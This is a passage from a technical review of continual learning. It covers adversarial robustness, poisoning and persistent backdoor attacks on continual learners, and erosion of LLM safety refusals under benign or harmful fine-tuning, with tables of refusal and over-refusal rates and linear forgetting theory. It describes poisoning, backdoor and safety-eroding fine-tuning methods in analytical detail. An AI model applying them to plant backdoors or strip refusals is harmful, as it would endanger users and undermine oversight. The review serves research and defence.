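
### Adjusting scores and choosing what to store

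The first of the two remedies that Mi and colleagues propose weakens the push against old classes. Before computing the loss, it replaces each score zᵢ with

zᵢ′ = zᵢ − vᵢ, where vᵢ = −log(nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ) − αᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of training images in class i and αᵢ is a setting. Old classes have fewer images, so they have a larger vᵢ, which reduces their scores more. This lowers their probability on current images, so training on those images pushes their scores down less. On stored images, the adjustment raises the probability of the current classes, so training pushes their scores down more. Classes that have not yet appeared get the average adjustment.

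The second remedy concerns the replay memory. Mi and colleagues argue that a network overfits a small set of stored images, which makes its gradients on old classes misleading, so the network learns little from the perturbations that adversarial training finds with them. Misleading gradients can also make a model look robust, because an attack that follows them misses perturbations that would work. As evidence, they found that the network's gradients agreed more with those of the jointly trained network when the memory held 5,120 images than when it held 200. But disagreement shows only that the two networks differ, and each network's gradients could still be a good guide to the perturbations that make it misclassify.

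To choose better images for the memory, they run ten PGD steps on each image, count how many of the steps fool the model, and store a random selection of the images with a count below five. Bai and colleagues had done the opposite, adding images near the decision boundary to the memory, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.71% to 10.88%.

The largest gains came with TRADES, a form of adversarial training from Zhang and colleagues that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. These are class-incremental results on Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images:

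| | Without remedies | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 22.42 | 43.34 |
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 15.72 | 19.85 |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | 15.53 | 18.35 |
| Forgetting of robustness (points) | 64.95 | 30.78 |

The remedies halved the forgetting of robustness, but final robust accuracy rose by only three or four points. Part of the reason is that the model learned new tasks less well with the remedies, so it had less robustness to forget. The averages imply that robust accuracy on the first four tasks peaked at a mean of at least 65% without the remedies and at most 56% with them.

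In the *Supplementary Materials*, Mi and colleagues report much larger gains for a vision transformer, whose accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 17.71% to 30.24%. On Split Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from 2.21% to 2.79% even with 5,120 stored images. Data selection alone raised task-incremental accuracy under PGD from 51.33% to 59.50% but had no effect in the class-incremental scenario. Rejecting only the images that fooled the model at all ten steps worked equally well (59.88%), so most of the benefit seems to come from discarding the few most vulnerable images.

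### Holding outputs and gradients fixed

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, from February 2024, introduced a method that stores directions in which the weights must not move, rather than images. Double Gradient Projection (DGP) trains each task on clean images, with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the image. After each task, DGP takes a sample of 100 or 300 images and computes Xₗ, the matrix of inputs that they produce at layer l of the network. A later change ΔWₗ to that layer's weights leaves its output on those images unchanged if

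Xₗ ΔWₗ = 0

If this holds at every layer, the final outputs do not change either. An earlier method, gradient projection memory (GPM), uses this constraint alone. DGP adds a second one:

(∂Xₗ/∂X) ΔWₗ = 0

where X is the matrix of the images themselves. Together, the two constraints also fix the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input. Meeting them exactly could leave no room for learning, so DGP finds the directions that account for most of each matrix, stores only those, and projects later weight updates away from them.

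The reason the second constraint should protect robustness comes from a first-order approximation. Let mⱼ(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of wrong class j. For a small perturbation δ,

mⱼ(x + δ) ≈ mⱼ(x) + ∇mⱼ(x) · δ

The most damaging δ is then an FGSM step aimed at mⱼ, which lowers mⱼ by ε‖∇mⱼ(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. To first order, the model therefore resists every allowed perturbation if, for every wrong class j,

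mⱼ(x) > ε‖∇mⱼ(x)‖₁

GPM preserves the margin but lets the derivatives grow. Suppose the margin is 2 and the absolute derivatives sum to 10, so the model resists perturbations up to ε = 0.2. If later training keeps the margin at 2 but doubles the derivatives, every clean answer stays the same but the limit falls to 0.1. This can happen even in a linear model. DGP keeps both the margin and the derivatives fixed, which preserves the limit.

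### Where the argument stops holding

The approximation ignores curvature. If K bounds the curvature of mⱼ around x and the image has d pixel values, the worst perturbation can lower mⱼ by up to a further ½Kdε², and neither constraint stops K from growing. For the many networks built from linear pieces, the approximation is exact until the perturbation crosses into another piece. Later training can move the boundaries between pieces closer to the image without changing the outputs or gradients at the image.

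DGP also weakens its second constraint to save computation. It first sums the derivatives over all pixels instead of using each one separately. The sum gives the effect of brightening every pixel by the same amount, but an attacker can brighten some pixels and darken others. In a two-pixel image, the gradients (1, 1) and (101, −99) have the same sum, but the first allows a first-order drop of 2ε and the second a drop of 200ε.

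As a check, the experiments tracked the cosine similarity between the gradients on first-task images before and after training on later tasks. With DGP, this similarity declined slowly. But cosine similarity ignores length, so it stays at 1 if a gradient doubles in size without changing direction, even though a perturbation half as large can now fool the model.

Every task adds directions to the store, but a layer has only as many independent directions as it has inputs. As the store fills, the model has less freedom to learn. Once the store is full, DGP compresses it, which removes some protection for old tasks. DGP also needs twice as much memory and computation as GPM. At the first layer, the second constraint would prevent any change, so each task gets its own first layer. The model therefore needs a task label for each input on all four benchmarks.

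Cho and colleagues extended the approximation to second order. Their method, FLAIR, trains the new model to match the old one in how much its outputs change when an image is perturbed, which captures both gradient and curvature. On Split CIFAR-10 without stored images, adding this matching term reduced forgetting of robustness from 28.41 to 22.09 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 15.84% to 17.02%. Without stored images, FLAIR can match the two models only on the new task's images, so it protects the gradients on old images indirectly.

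### What the second constraint achieved

The four benchmarks had ten tasks each. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels differently for each task, Rotated MNIST turns the digits by different angles, and the other two split photographs by class. The experiments compared DGP with other continual learning methods trained with the same gradient penalty. Each fall reported below is the average drop, in percentage points, between the end of training on a task and the end of all training.

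| Benchmark and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Fall on clean inputs | Fall under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, GPM | 97.2 | 70.4 | 1 | 11 |
| Permuted MNIST, DGP | 97.6 | 81.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated MNIST, GPM | 97.1 | 68.8 | 1 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST, DGP | 98.1 | 81.6 | 0 | −2 |
| Split-CIFAR100, GPM | – | 34.4 | – | 13 |
| Split-CIFAR100, DGP | – | 36.6 | – | 12 |

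The GPM rows for MNIST are the clearest evidence that preserving accuracy does not preserve robustness. GPM prevented almost all forgetting on clean inputs, but its accuracy under attack still fell by 10 or 11 points. Adding the second constraint removed that loss, as expected from the first-order argument. On Split-CIFAR100, however, the constraint made almost no difference under AutoAttack.

The table omits clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 because the published columns for clean images and FGSM appear to be swapped. As printed, every method does better under attack than on clean images. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own certified method with DGP, exchanges the two columns. DGP then has higher clean accuracy than GPM (67.2% against 58.2%) instead of lower (48.0% against 53.7%). But the text of the DGP paper describes DGP as slightly worse than GPM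 on clean images, which fits the printed labels, so it remains unclear how much the second constraint reduces clean accuracy. For Split-miniImageNet under AutoAttack, *SHIELD* lists 32.1% for DGP and 26.3% for GPM, compared with 20% for guessing.

Krukowski and colleagues also write that the DGP paper found that projection itself makes a model easier to attack. The paper reports no such finding, and its final results suggest the opposite, since GPM scored 70.4% under AutoAttack on Permuted MNIST and unprotected training scored 14.1%. Projection could still make each new task less robust when the model first learns it. The reported averages and falls in accuracy imply that, on Permuted MNIST, accuracy under AutoAttack just after learning a task averaged about 82% without protection, 80% with GPM and 83% with DGP. On Split-CIFAR100, the figures were about 51%, 46% and 47%. Projection may therefore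 reduce robustness on new tasks by a few points when the benchmark is harder, probably because protecting old tasks rules out some of the directions in which the weights could move.

### Attack strength and misleading gradients

The evaluations used attacks of very different sizes:

| Experiment | Scenario | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Class-incremental | 8/255, 7 steps | 8/255 |
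| Cho and colleagues | Class-incremental | 8/255, 20 steps | 8/255 |
| Mi and colleagues | Class- and task-incremental | 8/255, 20 steps | 8/255 |
| DGP, MNIST benchmarks | Task-incremental | 40/255 | 20/255 |
| DGP, photographs | Task-incremental | 4/255 | 2/255 |

DGP's AutoAttack tests on photographs limited perturbations to a quarter of the size that the other three used. Its MNIST limit was 20/255, or about 0.08, far below the 0.3 that Kim and Lee used. A first-order argument works best for small perturbations, so these results do not show that DGP would resist attacks of the usual size.

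Misleading gradients affect several of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained iCaRL scored 36.83% under seven-step PGD but 16.71% under AutoAttack. Adding boundary images to the memory barely changed the PGD figure but lowered the AutoAttack figure by six points, a drop that testing with PGD alone would have missed. Cho and colleagues' figures for a similar combination were much closer, at 27.29% under twenty-step PGD and 25.87% under AutoAttack.

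The most extreme case is gradient episodic memory in the DGP experiments. On Permuted MNIST, it scored 75.5% under PGD but 12.1% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack's perturbations were limited to half the size. Just after learning each task, the model had averaged about 78% under AutoAttack. Most of that robustness was lost during later training, yet the model's score under PGD fell by only 9 points.

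A gradient-free attack tests the claim about small memories more directly. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Mi and colleagues used RayS, which relies only on the model's answers. Replay with TRADES and 200 stored images withstood RayS 7.55% of the time and AutoAttack 15.53% of the time. An attack without gradients should not normally do better, so the gap suggests that the gradients were hiding weaknesses. With both remedies, the figures were close, at 17.49% and 18.35%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the supplement does not state the perturbation size for RayS and clean accuracy without the remedies varied widely between runs.

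AutoAttack can also be a weaker test than PGD. In most of Mi and colleagues' task-incremental results, models scored slightly higher under AutoAttack. It may have stopped as soon as any of the ten classes ranked above the correct one, even if that class belonged to another task and so was not an allowed answer.

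## Experiments that tamper with later training data

Poisoning the data of one task can make a continual learner fail on another, because it uses the same weights for both. Almost all the experiments below measure accuracy on clean inputs, so they show how much the adversary worsens forgetting.

### Making a new task erase an old one

The early attacks relied on triggers. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) extended a backdoor attack from EWC to other regularisation-based methods and to generative replay. The attacker adds images with a trigger and a false label to the training data, exploiting the mechanisms the learner uses to retain old knowledge.

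The attack in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) needed no trigger. Han and colleagues trained a second network to add noise to the images of the last of five tasks, so that a model learning from them would fail on one chosen earlier task but keep its outputs on the others. On permuted MNIST, EWC's final accuracy on task 1 was 90.3% after clean training, 86.6% when the last task's images carried random noise, and 60.1% under attack. A network with no protection against forgetting scored 80.6%, so the attack more than cancelled the benefit of EWC. Accuracy on the other four tasks stayed above 93%, so a defender who had discarded the data of task 1 would have noticed nothing. The attack was much less precise on Split MNIST, where aiming it at task 1 lowered EWC's accuracy by 5 points on that task and 16 on task 2.

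Their attacker needs the data of every task, which is more than the defender has. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. Its attacker has the current model and the next task's data, and uses the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old data. The attacker then looks for noise to add to the next task's data so that a model trained on it will do badly on these substitutes.

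On CIFAR-100, the attack's noise at size 0.1 raised EWC's forgetting from 5.2 to 12.6 points, while random noise of the same size left it at 5.1. A version of the attack that also tries to preserve accuracy on the new task, to avoid suspicion, raised it to 9.5. At size 0.3, forgetting was 29.1 points under the main attack and 12.2 under random noise. For Riemannian walk, another method that penalises weight changes, random noise of that size did more damage than the main attack (25.5 points against 21.6). The results at size 0.1 are therefore better evidence that the attack's design matters. The 2024 conference version of *BrainWash* reports that the attack also works on replay.

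### The same poison in joint training

Poisoned data can harm any model, so these results do not show whether learning in sequence makes the harm worse. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) includes a control experiment that answers this question. The attacker can alter the images of one task but has no access to the model or the other tasks. The attack applies an ordinary image corruption, such as blur, to either the whole task or half of its classes. In the second case, the blur distinguishes those classes from the rest, so the model can learn to recognise blur instead of the objects.

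They poisoned the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks in the class-incremental scenario, and gave the same poisoned data to a network that learned all the classes together. These are the final accuracies on the tasks before and after the poisoned one, in per cent:

| Training | Data of task 3 | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Clean | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| Joint | Half the classes corrupted | 93.8 | 92.7 |
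| LwF | Clean | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| LwF | All classes corrupted | 59.1 | 65.4 |
| LwF | Half the classes corrupted | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| EWC | Clean | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| EWC | Half the classes corrupted | 3.7 | 24.9 |

The joint network lost nothing on the other classes, while LwF lost 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. This is the clearest evidence in the poisoning experiments that learning in sequence itself creates a weakness. The joint network trains on clean images of the other classes throughout, which corrects the poison's effect on the shared weights, but a continual learner without stored data lacks this correction. Pawlak and colleagues found that stored clean examples weaken the attack, as this explanation predicts. The EWC rows add little evidence because EWC had already forgotten most of the earlier tasks.

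The strength of protection also affects how the damage is divided between earlier and later tasks. When Pawlak and colleagues protected old tasks ten times more strongly, the relative accuracy loss grew from 3.1 to 7.1 on earlier tasks and shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 on later ones. A learner that retains more has more accuracy to lose in an attack, but the poisoned task also changes its weights less.

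The attack is limited in practice because the attacker must corrupt nearly all the images of the chosen classes. It can still escape notice, because a defender usually takes validation images from the same poisoned batch. Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting a poisoned task by how far training on it moves the network's internal activations, and undoing the update if the change is suspicious. Their detector caught 80% of attacks when whole tasks were corrupt and 60% when half the classes were. Its overall accuracy, 92.3% and 86.2% respectively, is less informative because 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%.

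### Poisoning the generator

Generative replay lets an attacker delay the damage. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, mislabelled a quarter of each task's training images and added a faint pattern to each mislabelled image, with the pattern depending on the image. The classifier learns to give the false label only when the pattern is present, so it still does well on clean images of the current task. The generator also trains on the poisoned images, but it reproduces the false labels without most of the patterns. When the next task begins, the learner rehearses mislabelled images that look ordinary, and its accuracy on the old task collapses.

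On Split MNIST, accuracy on each task stayed near 100% while the learner was training on it, but fell to about 25% once the learner moved on. On Split CIFAR-10 it fell to zero, as it did without any replay. A separate test supports the explanation, because even when 90% of the training images carried a pattern, only about 40% of the generated images did, whereas a fixed white square appeared in almost the same proportion of generated images as training images.

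The effect of poisoning fewer images is less clear. With false labels on 5% of the images, accuracy on old tasks stayed above 70%. In another experiment at the same rate, the attacker prepared the poison on a network with a different architecture from the victim's, and accuracy fell to 35%. An attacker who knows less about the victim should not do more damage, so the damage may depend heavily on the victim network or on chance.

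### Choosing what the model rehearses

The attack in *Amnesia* changes no data at all. The attacker, an insider who controls the replay sampler, can read the stored labels and a log of the model's past losses, but cannot alter an image, a label or a weight. A monitor checks two things: the number of rehearsed images must stay fixed, and the mix of classes must stay close to normal. Within those limits the attacker solves

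maximise Σ_c u_c p_c subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ

where p_c is the share of rehearsal that goes to class c, p₀ is the normal mix, and u_c is the attacker's estimate of the harm done by rehearsing class c more. D measures the difference between the two mixes. One version of the attack uses total variation, which is the share of rehearsal that moves from one class to another. The other uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises extreme changes more heavily. The default limit δ is 0.1 in both.

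These are results for the Kullback–Leibler version:

| Benchmark and method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Forgetting, clean (points) | Forgetting, attacked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, plain replay | 50.4 | 29.3 | 55.1 | 82.7 |
| Split CIFAR-10, ER-ACE | 65.2 | 34.2 | 15.2 | 56.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100, ER-ACE | 44.2 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 65.6 |
| CORe50, ER-ACE | 68.7 | 36.0 | 24.5 | 75.7 |
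| Tiny-ImageNet, ER-ACE | 23.5 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 45.1 |

The losses are very large for such a small change in rehearsal, and the paper's other figures make it doubtful that the class mix caused them. The best attack under this formula would use its whole allowance, but for plain replay on Split CIFAR-10, 95% of the batches used at most 5% of it. A batch holds 50 rehearsed images by default, so moving one image between classes uses 20% of the total-variation allowance. The attack can therefore hardly have changed the mix in most batches.

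An ablation on ER-ACE gives similar evidence. When the attack keeps the limit but favors no class, the formula returns the normal mix, so the attack should have no effect. Accuracy still fell from 65.2% to 45.1%, a loss of 20 points, compared with 31 under the full attack. Attacked runs may have rehearsed fewer images than clean ones, or less useful images within each class. A run with the normal sampler and the same number of rehearsed images would help to separate these causes. Replay systems are clearly sensitive to the sampler, but the experiments do not establish how much harm an attacker can do within the stated limits.

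### Blocking tasks that have not arrived

Kluss and Bunzel tested six attacks, aimed mainly at what the model has yet to learn, against iCaRL, ER-ACE and a method that adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. Each task was a single class of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They report 4,480 simulations, although the counts in their table add up to 4,500. Half of the runs were clean comparisons.

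Two of the attacks swap whole classes. In the label swap, images of an early class carry the label of a later one. This lowered accuracy on the later class for every pair of digits, by up to 62 points with iCaRL, and by up to 40 points on CIFAR-10 with the expanding network. A network trained on the same data all at once should still label real images of the later class correctly, so this damage seems to depend on learning in sequence. In the image swap, an early class keeps its label but receives the images of a later class. The largest drop was 60 points, when the first digit received the images of the last. The order of training may matter less in this attack, because any network that sees the same images under two labels, in roughly equal numbers, can do little better than guess between them. Kluss and Bunzel did not train a network on all the data at once to check.

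The other four attacks use PGD to perturb images instead of swapping them. Two perturb the later task's own images, and they brought accuracy on its clean test images close to zero for all three methods. But this is ordinary poisoning of the task that fails, and it might work on any classifier. The remaining two perturb an earlier task's images and leave the later task clean. This hidden form of attack would be the hardest to notice, but both versions were weak. The first had no effect on the expanding network, slightly lowered ER-ACE's accuracy in five of eight cases, and raised iCaRL's accuracy on the later task in five of eight. The second lowered accuracy on later tasks by at most about 10 points, apart from a few outliers in both directions, and average forgetting was negative.

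The perturbations were also larger than those in most evasion experiments. Their ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) could be up to 6. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about 0.11, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255.

Kluss and Bunzel conclude that poisoning one task can reduce accuracy on that task or a later one, and that attacks on a model's ability to learn also cause forgetting. The label swap supports the first conclusion, and Pawlak and colleagues had already found harm to later tasks in 2025. Whether the second holds depends on the attack. The image swap raised forgetting by up to about 25 points, but the subtler attacks on later tasks sometimes reduced it.

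### Backdoors that outlast later tasks

Later training can erase a backdoor from a continual learner, just as it can erase anything else the model has learned. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors lose their effect as new data change the weights. It proposes two attacks designed to persist. One subtly changes how the loss is computed on every task, and the other poisons a single task and ties the backdoor to the parts of the network that change least. Both remained effective across several continual learning methods.

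Backdoors do not always fade. Abbasi and colleagues describe an earlier one that still worked after the model had learned new tasks. The second design suggests that a defense that protects old tasks by keeping certain weights from changing will also protect a backdoor that depends on those weights.

### What each attacker must control

The attacks on image classifiers differ greatly in the access they assume:

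| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attack exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Data of all tasks, the model and its method | Regularisation without old data to check against |
| Abbasi and colleagues | The model and the data of the next task | Regularisation, and later also replay |
| Pawlak and colleagues | Most of the images in half of one task's classes | Regularisation without stored examples |
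| Kang and colleagues | Part of every task's data and a substitute model | A generator that copies labels but loses patterns |
| *Amnesia* | The sampler, stored labels and loss logs | Replay from a memory buffer |
| Kluss and Bunzel, swaps | One task's data, and a label or images from another | Replay and expanding networks |
| Kluss and Bunzel, PGD | The same, plus the model and its method | Replay and expanding networks |

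Regularisation-based methods are vulnerable to an attacker who controls only new data, because they keep no old data to counteract it. Replay provides such data, but it protects the learner only if the stored examples are clean and the learner uses them. An attacker can therefore undermine replay by corrupting examples before they are stored, corrupting the generator that produces replayed examples, or taking over the sampler that selects them. The number of tasks the attacker can poison also matters, and it is one of the conditions in the theorems on when a learner can withstand poisoning.

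### Language models that forget to refuse

A company that sells access to a language model typically trains it to refuse harmful requests, and may then let customers fine-tune it on their own data. Refusing is the earlier task, and learning from the customer's data is the later one. A malicious customer needs less access than most of the attackers above, because the service is designed to accept training data from customers. Fine-tuning by an honest customer can also weaken the model's refusals.

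Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 10,000 examples of when to refuse and when to help. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, either alone or with harmful requests and compliant answers making up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with several continual learning methods, including dark experience replay, which stores old examples together with the model's original outputs and trains the model to reproduce those outputs. The figures are the percentages of harmful test requests that the final model answered:

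| Method | Harmless data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Training on mathematics problems caused most of the damage, even though the problems contain nothing about harmful requests. The effect depends on the data, since harmless film reviews left the rate at 6.2% and harmless code raised it to 46.4%. When 10% of the data was harmful, the rates were 78.3% for film reviews and 86.9% for code.

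EWC's penalty did not preserve the refusals on mathematics, even without an adversary. A-GEM's gradient projection worked on harmless data but much less well on harmful data, which pair the same kind of request with the opposite answer. Its protection is exact only for very small steps and covers only the stored examples. LwF, which stores nothing from the old task, collapsed at 20% harmful data. It may have collapsed earlier, because its published rates for 10% harmful data are identical to those for harmless data on all three tasks and may be a copying error. Dark experience replay held up best, with only 250 stored examples. With 50, the rate at 10% harmful data was still only 3.5%.

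### Several harmless tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks (completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. On average, the share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order mattered a great deal. Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests after training on science questions as the first task, but an average of 47.7% after sequences that ended with them.

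A standard test for forgetting would have missed most of this. Average forgetting on the tasks was at most 2.3 points under ordinary fine-tuning, while Llama's rate of harmful answers rose by 27.7 points. This resembles the image experiments in which models kept their clean accuracy but lost robustness.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also separated two things that replay can do. The model can train on approved answers to stored requests, or it can learn to match its own original outputs on them. They tested both on three of the orders, and also counted how often the models refused harmless requests that merely look harmful:

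| Model and training | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, approved answers | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, original outputs | 46.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama, approved answers | 1.2 | 77.2 |
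| Llama, original outputs | 4.9 | 74.9 |

Training the models to match their original outputs is the true test of retention, and it kept both near where they started. Training on approved answers teaches something new, and much of the safety it appeared to give Mistral came with a general tendency to refuse. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning made Llama refuse far fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. The models may therefore have lost more of their tendency to refuse than of their ability to recognise harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that a linear classifier can still pick out harmful requests from a model's internal activity after refusals have declined.

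Keeping the internal representation of refusal intact does not guarantee safe behaviour either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in Mistral's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. Training the model to match its original outputs kept this direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.976), but the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on approved answers changed the direction more (cosine similarity 0.718), yet the model answered 1.0%. All these rates come from plainly worded requests, so a user who rewords them could probably get more answered.

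### Theorems on the trade-off

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new skill, for two common safety-aware fine-tuning methods. The limits depend on how similar the safety data are to the original safety data, how much the contexts of the two tasks overlap, and the shape of the safety loss around the starting weights.

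*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) addresses methods that try to keep updates out of the directions that matter for safety. One such method, SafeLoRA, projects fine-tuning updates using the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments with 10% harmful data, models with SafeLoRA still answered 24.4% to 72.4% of harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but less accurate, and made one Qwen model both less safe and less accurate.

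The theorem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a possible reason. Under three geometric conditions, the loss on the safety task grows with the fourth power of training time, even if the first updates avoid the sensitive directions entirely. A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. Suppose the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights towards a sensitive direction with constant strength a. Starting from no movement in that direction, the weights have moved a distance d ≈ ½at² after time t. Near a minimum, the safety loss rises with the square of that distance, in proportion to its sharpness κ:

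½κd² ≈ ⅛κa²t⁴

Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by sixteen, so a short trial run would be falsely reassuring. But if a method removed the same directions from every update, the weights could never move along them. The argument therefore applies to methods that project only once, or to cases where the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Certified limits on updates would have to cover both cases.

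The measurements on Llama do not show steady acceleration. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 30.4% during the first task, stayed there through the second and reached 43.3% after the third. This does not refute the theorem, because the rate of harmful answers differs from the safety loss and each new task changes how training moves the weights. But the fourth-power law cannot yet predict how much a given sequence of tasks will weaken a model's refusals.

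## Mathematical models of how a new task damages an old one

The networks in these experiments are too complicated to analyse exactly, so most theory starts from linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. For these models, one can use the geometry of two tasks to calculate how much learning the new one damages the old one. In the theoretical results below, forgetting means a rise in error or loss on the old task, although some of the experiments report the fall in accuracy.

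### Learning as a series of projections

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a linear model that learns regression tasks one at a time without any protection against forgetting. The model has more weights than a task has independent inputs, so many settings of the weights fit each task perfectly. They assume that at least one setting, w*, fits all the tasks. When gradient descent runs to convergence on task t, it finds the nearest weights that fit the task. This is a projection:

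wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*)

Here wₜ is the vector of weights after task t, and the projection Pₜ keeps only the part of the error wₜ₋₁ − w* that has no effect on the predictions for task t. A projection never lengthens a vector, so no task moves the weights further from w*. The model can still get worse on an old task, because the remaining error can turn towards a direction that affects the predictions for that task.

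With two tasks, the damage depends on the angles between the spaces that their inputs span. Evron and colleagues prove that the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when all of these angles are 0° or 90°. In the simplest case there is one angle, θ. If w* and the inputs have length at most 1, the squared error on task 1 after learning task 2 can reach

cos²θ · (1 − cos²θ)

The damage peaks at 0.25 when the angle θ between the two tasks is 45°, so tasks that partly overlap do the most harm. If the two tasks keep alternating, the worst angle moves towards zero, because nearly identical tasks do little damage at first but the model corrects it slowly.

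A long sequence can do far more damage than a single new task. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which the average squared error on the tasks approaches 1, the maximum in their setting. In these sequences, consecutive tasks are similar, and most tasks lie close together, almost at right angles to the final one.

An example with two weights shows how this works. Let w* have length 1, and let the solutions to each task form a line through w*. The line for task 1 points along w*, and each later line is rotated one more degree, so the line for task 91 is at right angles to the first. Each projection multiplies the length of the error by cos 1°, or 0.99985, so after 90 projections the length is still 0.986. But the error now points in the direction that most affects performance on task 1, and the squared error on that task has risen from 0 to 0.97. Training on task 91 immediately after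 task 1 would have caused no forgetting.

Every label in such a sequence is correct, because w* fits all the tasks. In this model, an adversary can therefore make the learner forget almost everything by choosing only the tasks and their order.

The learner recovers if the tasks keep coming back. When three or more tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues bound forgetting after k rounds of training, each on one task, by T²/√k, where T is the number of tasks. With ten tasks, this bound is useful only after a thousand cycles, because until then it exceeds 1, the maximum possible forgetting. A second bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/k, but grows with the number of weights. If the learner picks each task at random, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of independent inputs per task.

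*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) finds similar behaviour in binary classification. It links regularised learning to projections onto convex sets, and shows that each task brings the learner closer to a solution for all the tasks. If the tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the remaining distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round.

### Tasks with different correct answers

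Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, drop the assumption that one set of weights fits every task. In their model, task t has its own true weights wₜ*, and its n training inputs are random Gaussian vectors. The model has p weights, with p larger than n, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². With r = 1 − n/p, learning task 2 raises the expected error on task 1 by

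(n/p)‖w₂* − w₁*‖² − (n/p)r‖w₁*‖² + nrσ²/(p − n − 1)

The positive term in ‖w₂* − w₁*‖² is the damage from the difference between the tasks. The negative term appears because n examples are too few for the model to learn all of task 1, so training on a similar task 2 can supply some of the rest. The last term is the effect of noise.

Suppose there is no noise, both true weight vectors have length 1, and there are twice as many weights as examples. Learning task 2 then lowers the error on task 1 by 0.25 if the tasks are identical, but raises it by 0.75 if their true weight vectors are at right angles and by 1.75 if they are opposite. Evron and colleagues found that tasks do no harm when their inputs are at right angles, but in this model the inputs of every task point in all directions and only the correct answers differ.

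As p grows with n fixed, forgetting falls to zero because the model learns almost nothing. In the same limit, the formula for its final error approaches the error of a model whose weights are all zero. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that, in a two-task model motivated by permuted inputs, the final model has a low error on the first task if it has enough surplus weights. This result is stronger than zero forgetting, because the model could not have a low error without learning the task.

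Lin and colleagues also report that making two tasks less alike can reduce forgetting. In a sequence of four tasks, the difference between tasks 1 and 2 enters the total with the coefficient

(1 − r)(r³ + r² − r)

This is negative only if r is below 0.618, which means fewer than about 2.6 weights per training example. The paper's discussion of this case omits that condition. The negative part comes from the error on task 2 just after the model learns it. If task 1 was very different, what the model retains from it makes that error larger, so the model has less to forget later. The average final error over all tasks always rises as tasks become less alike.

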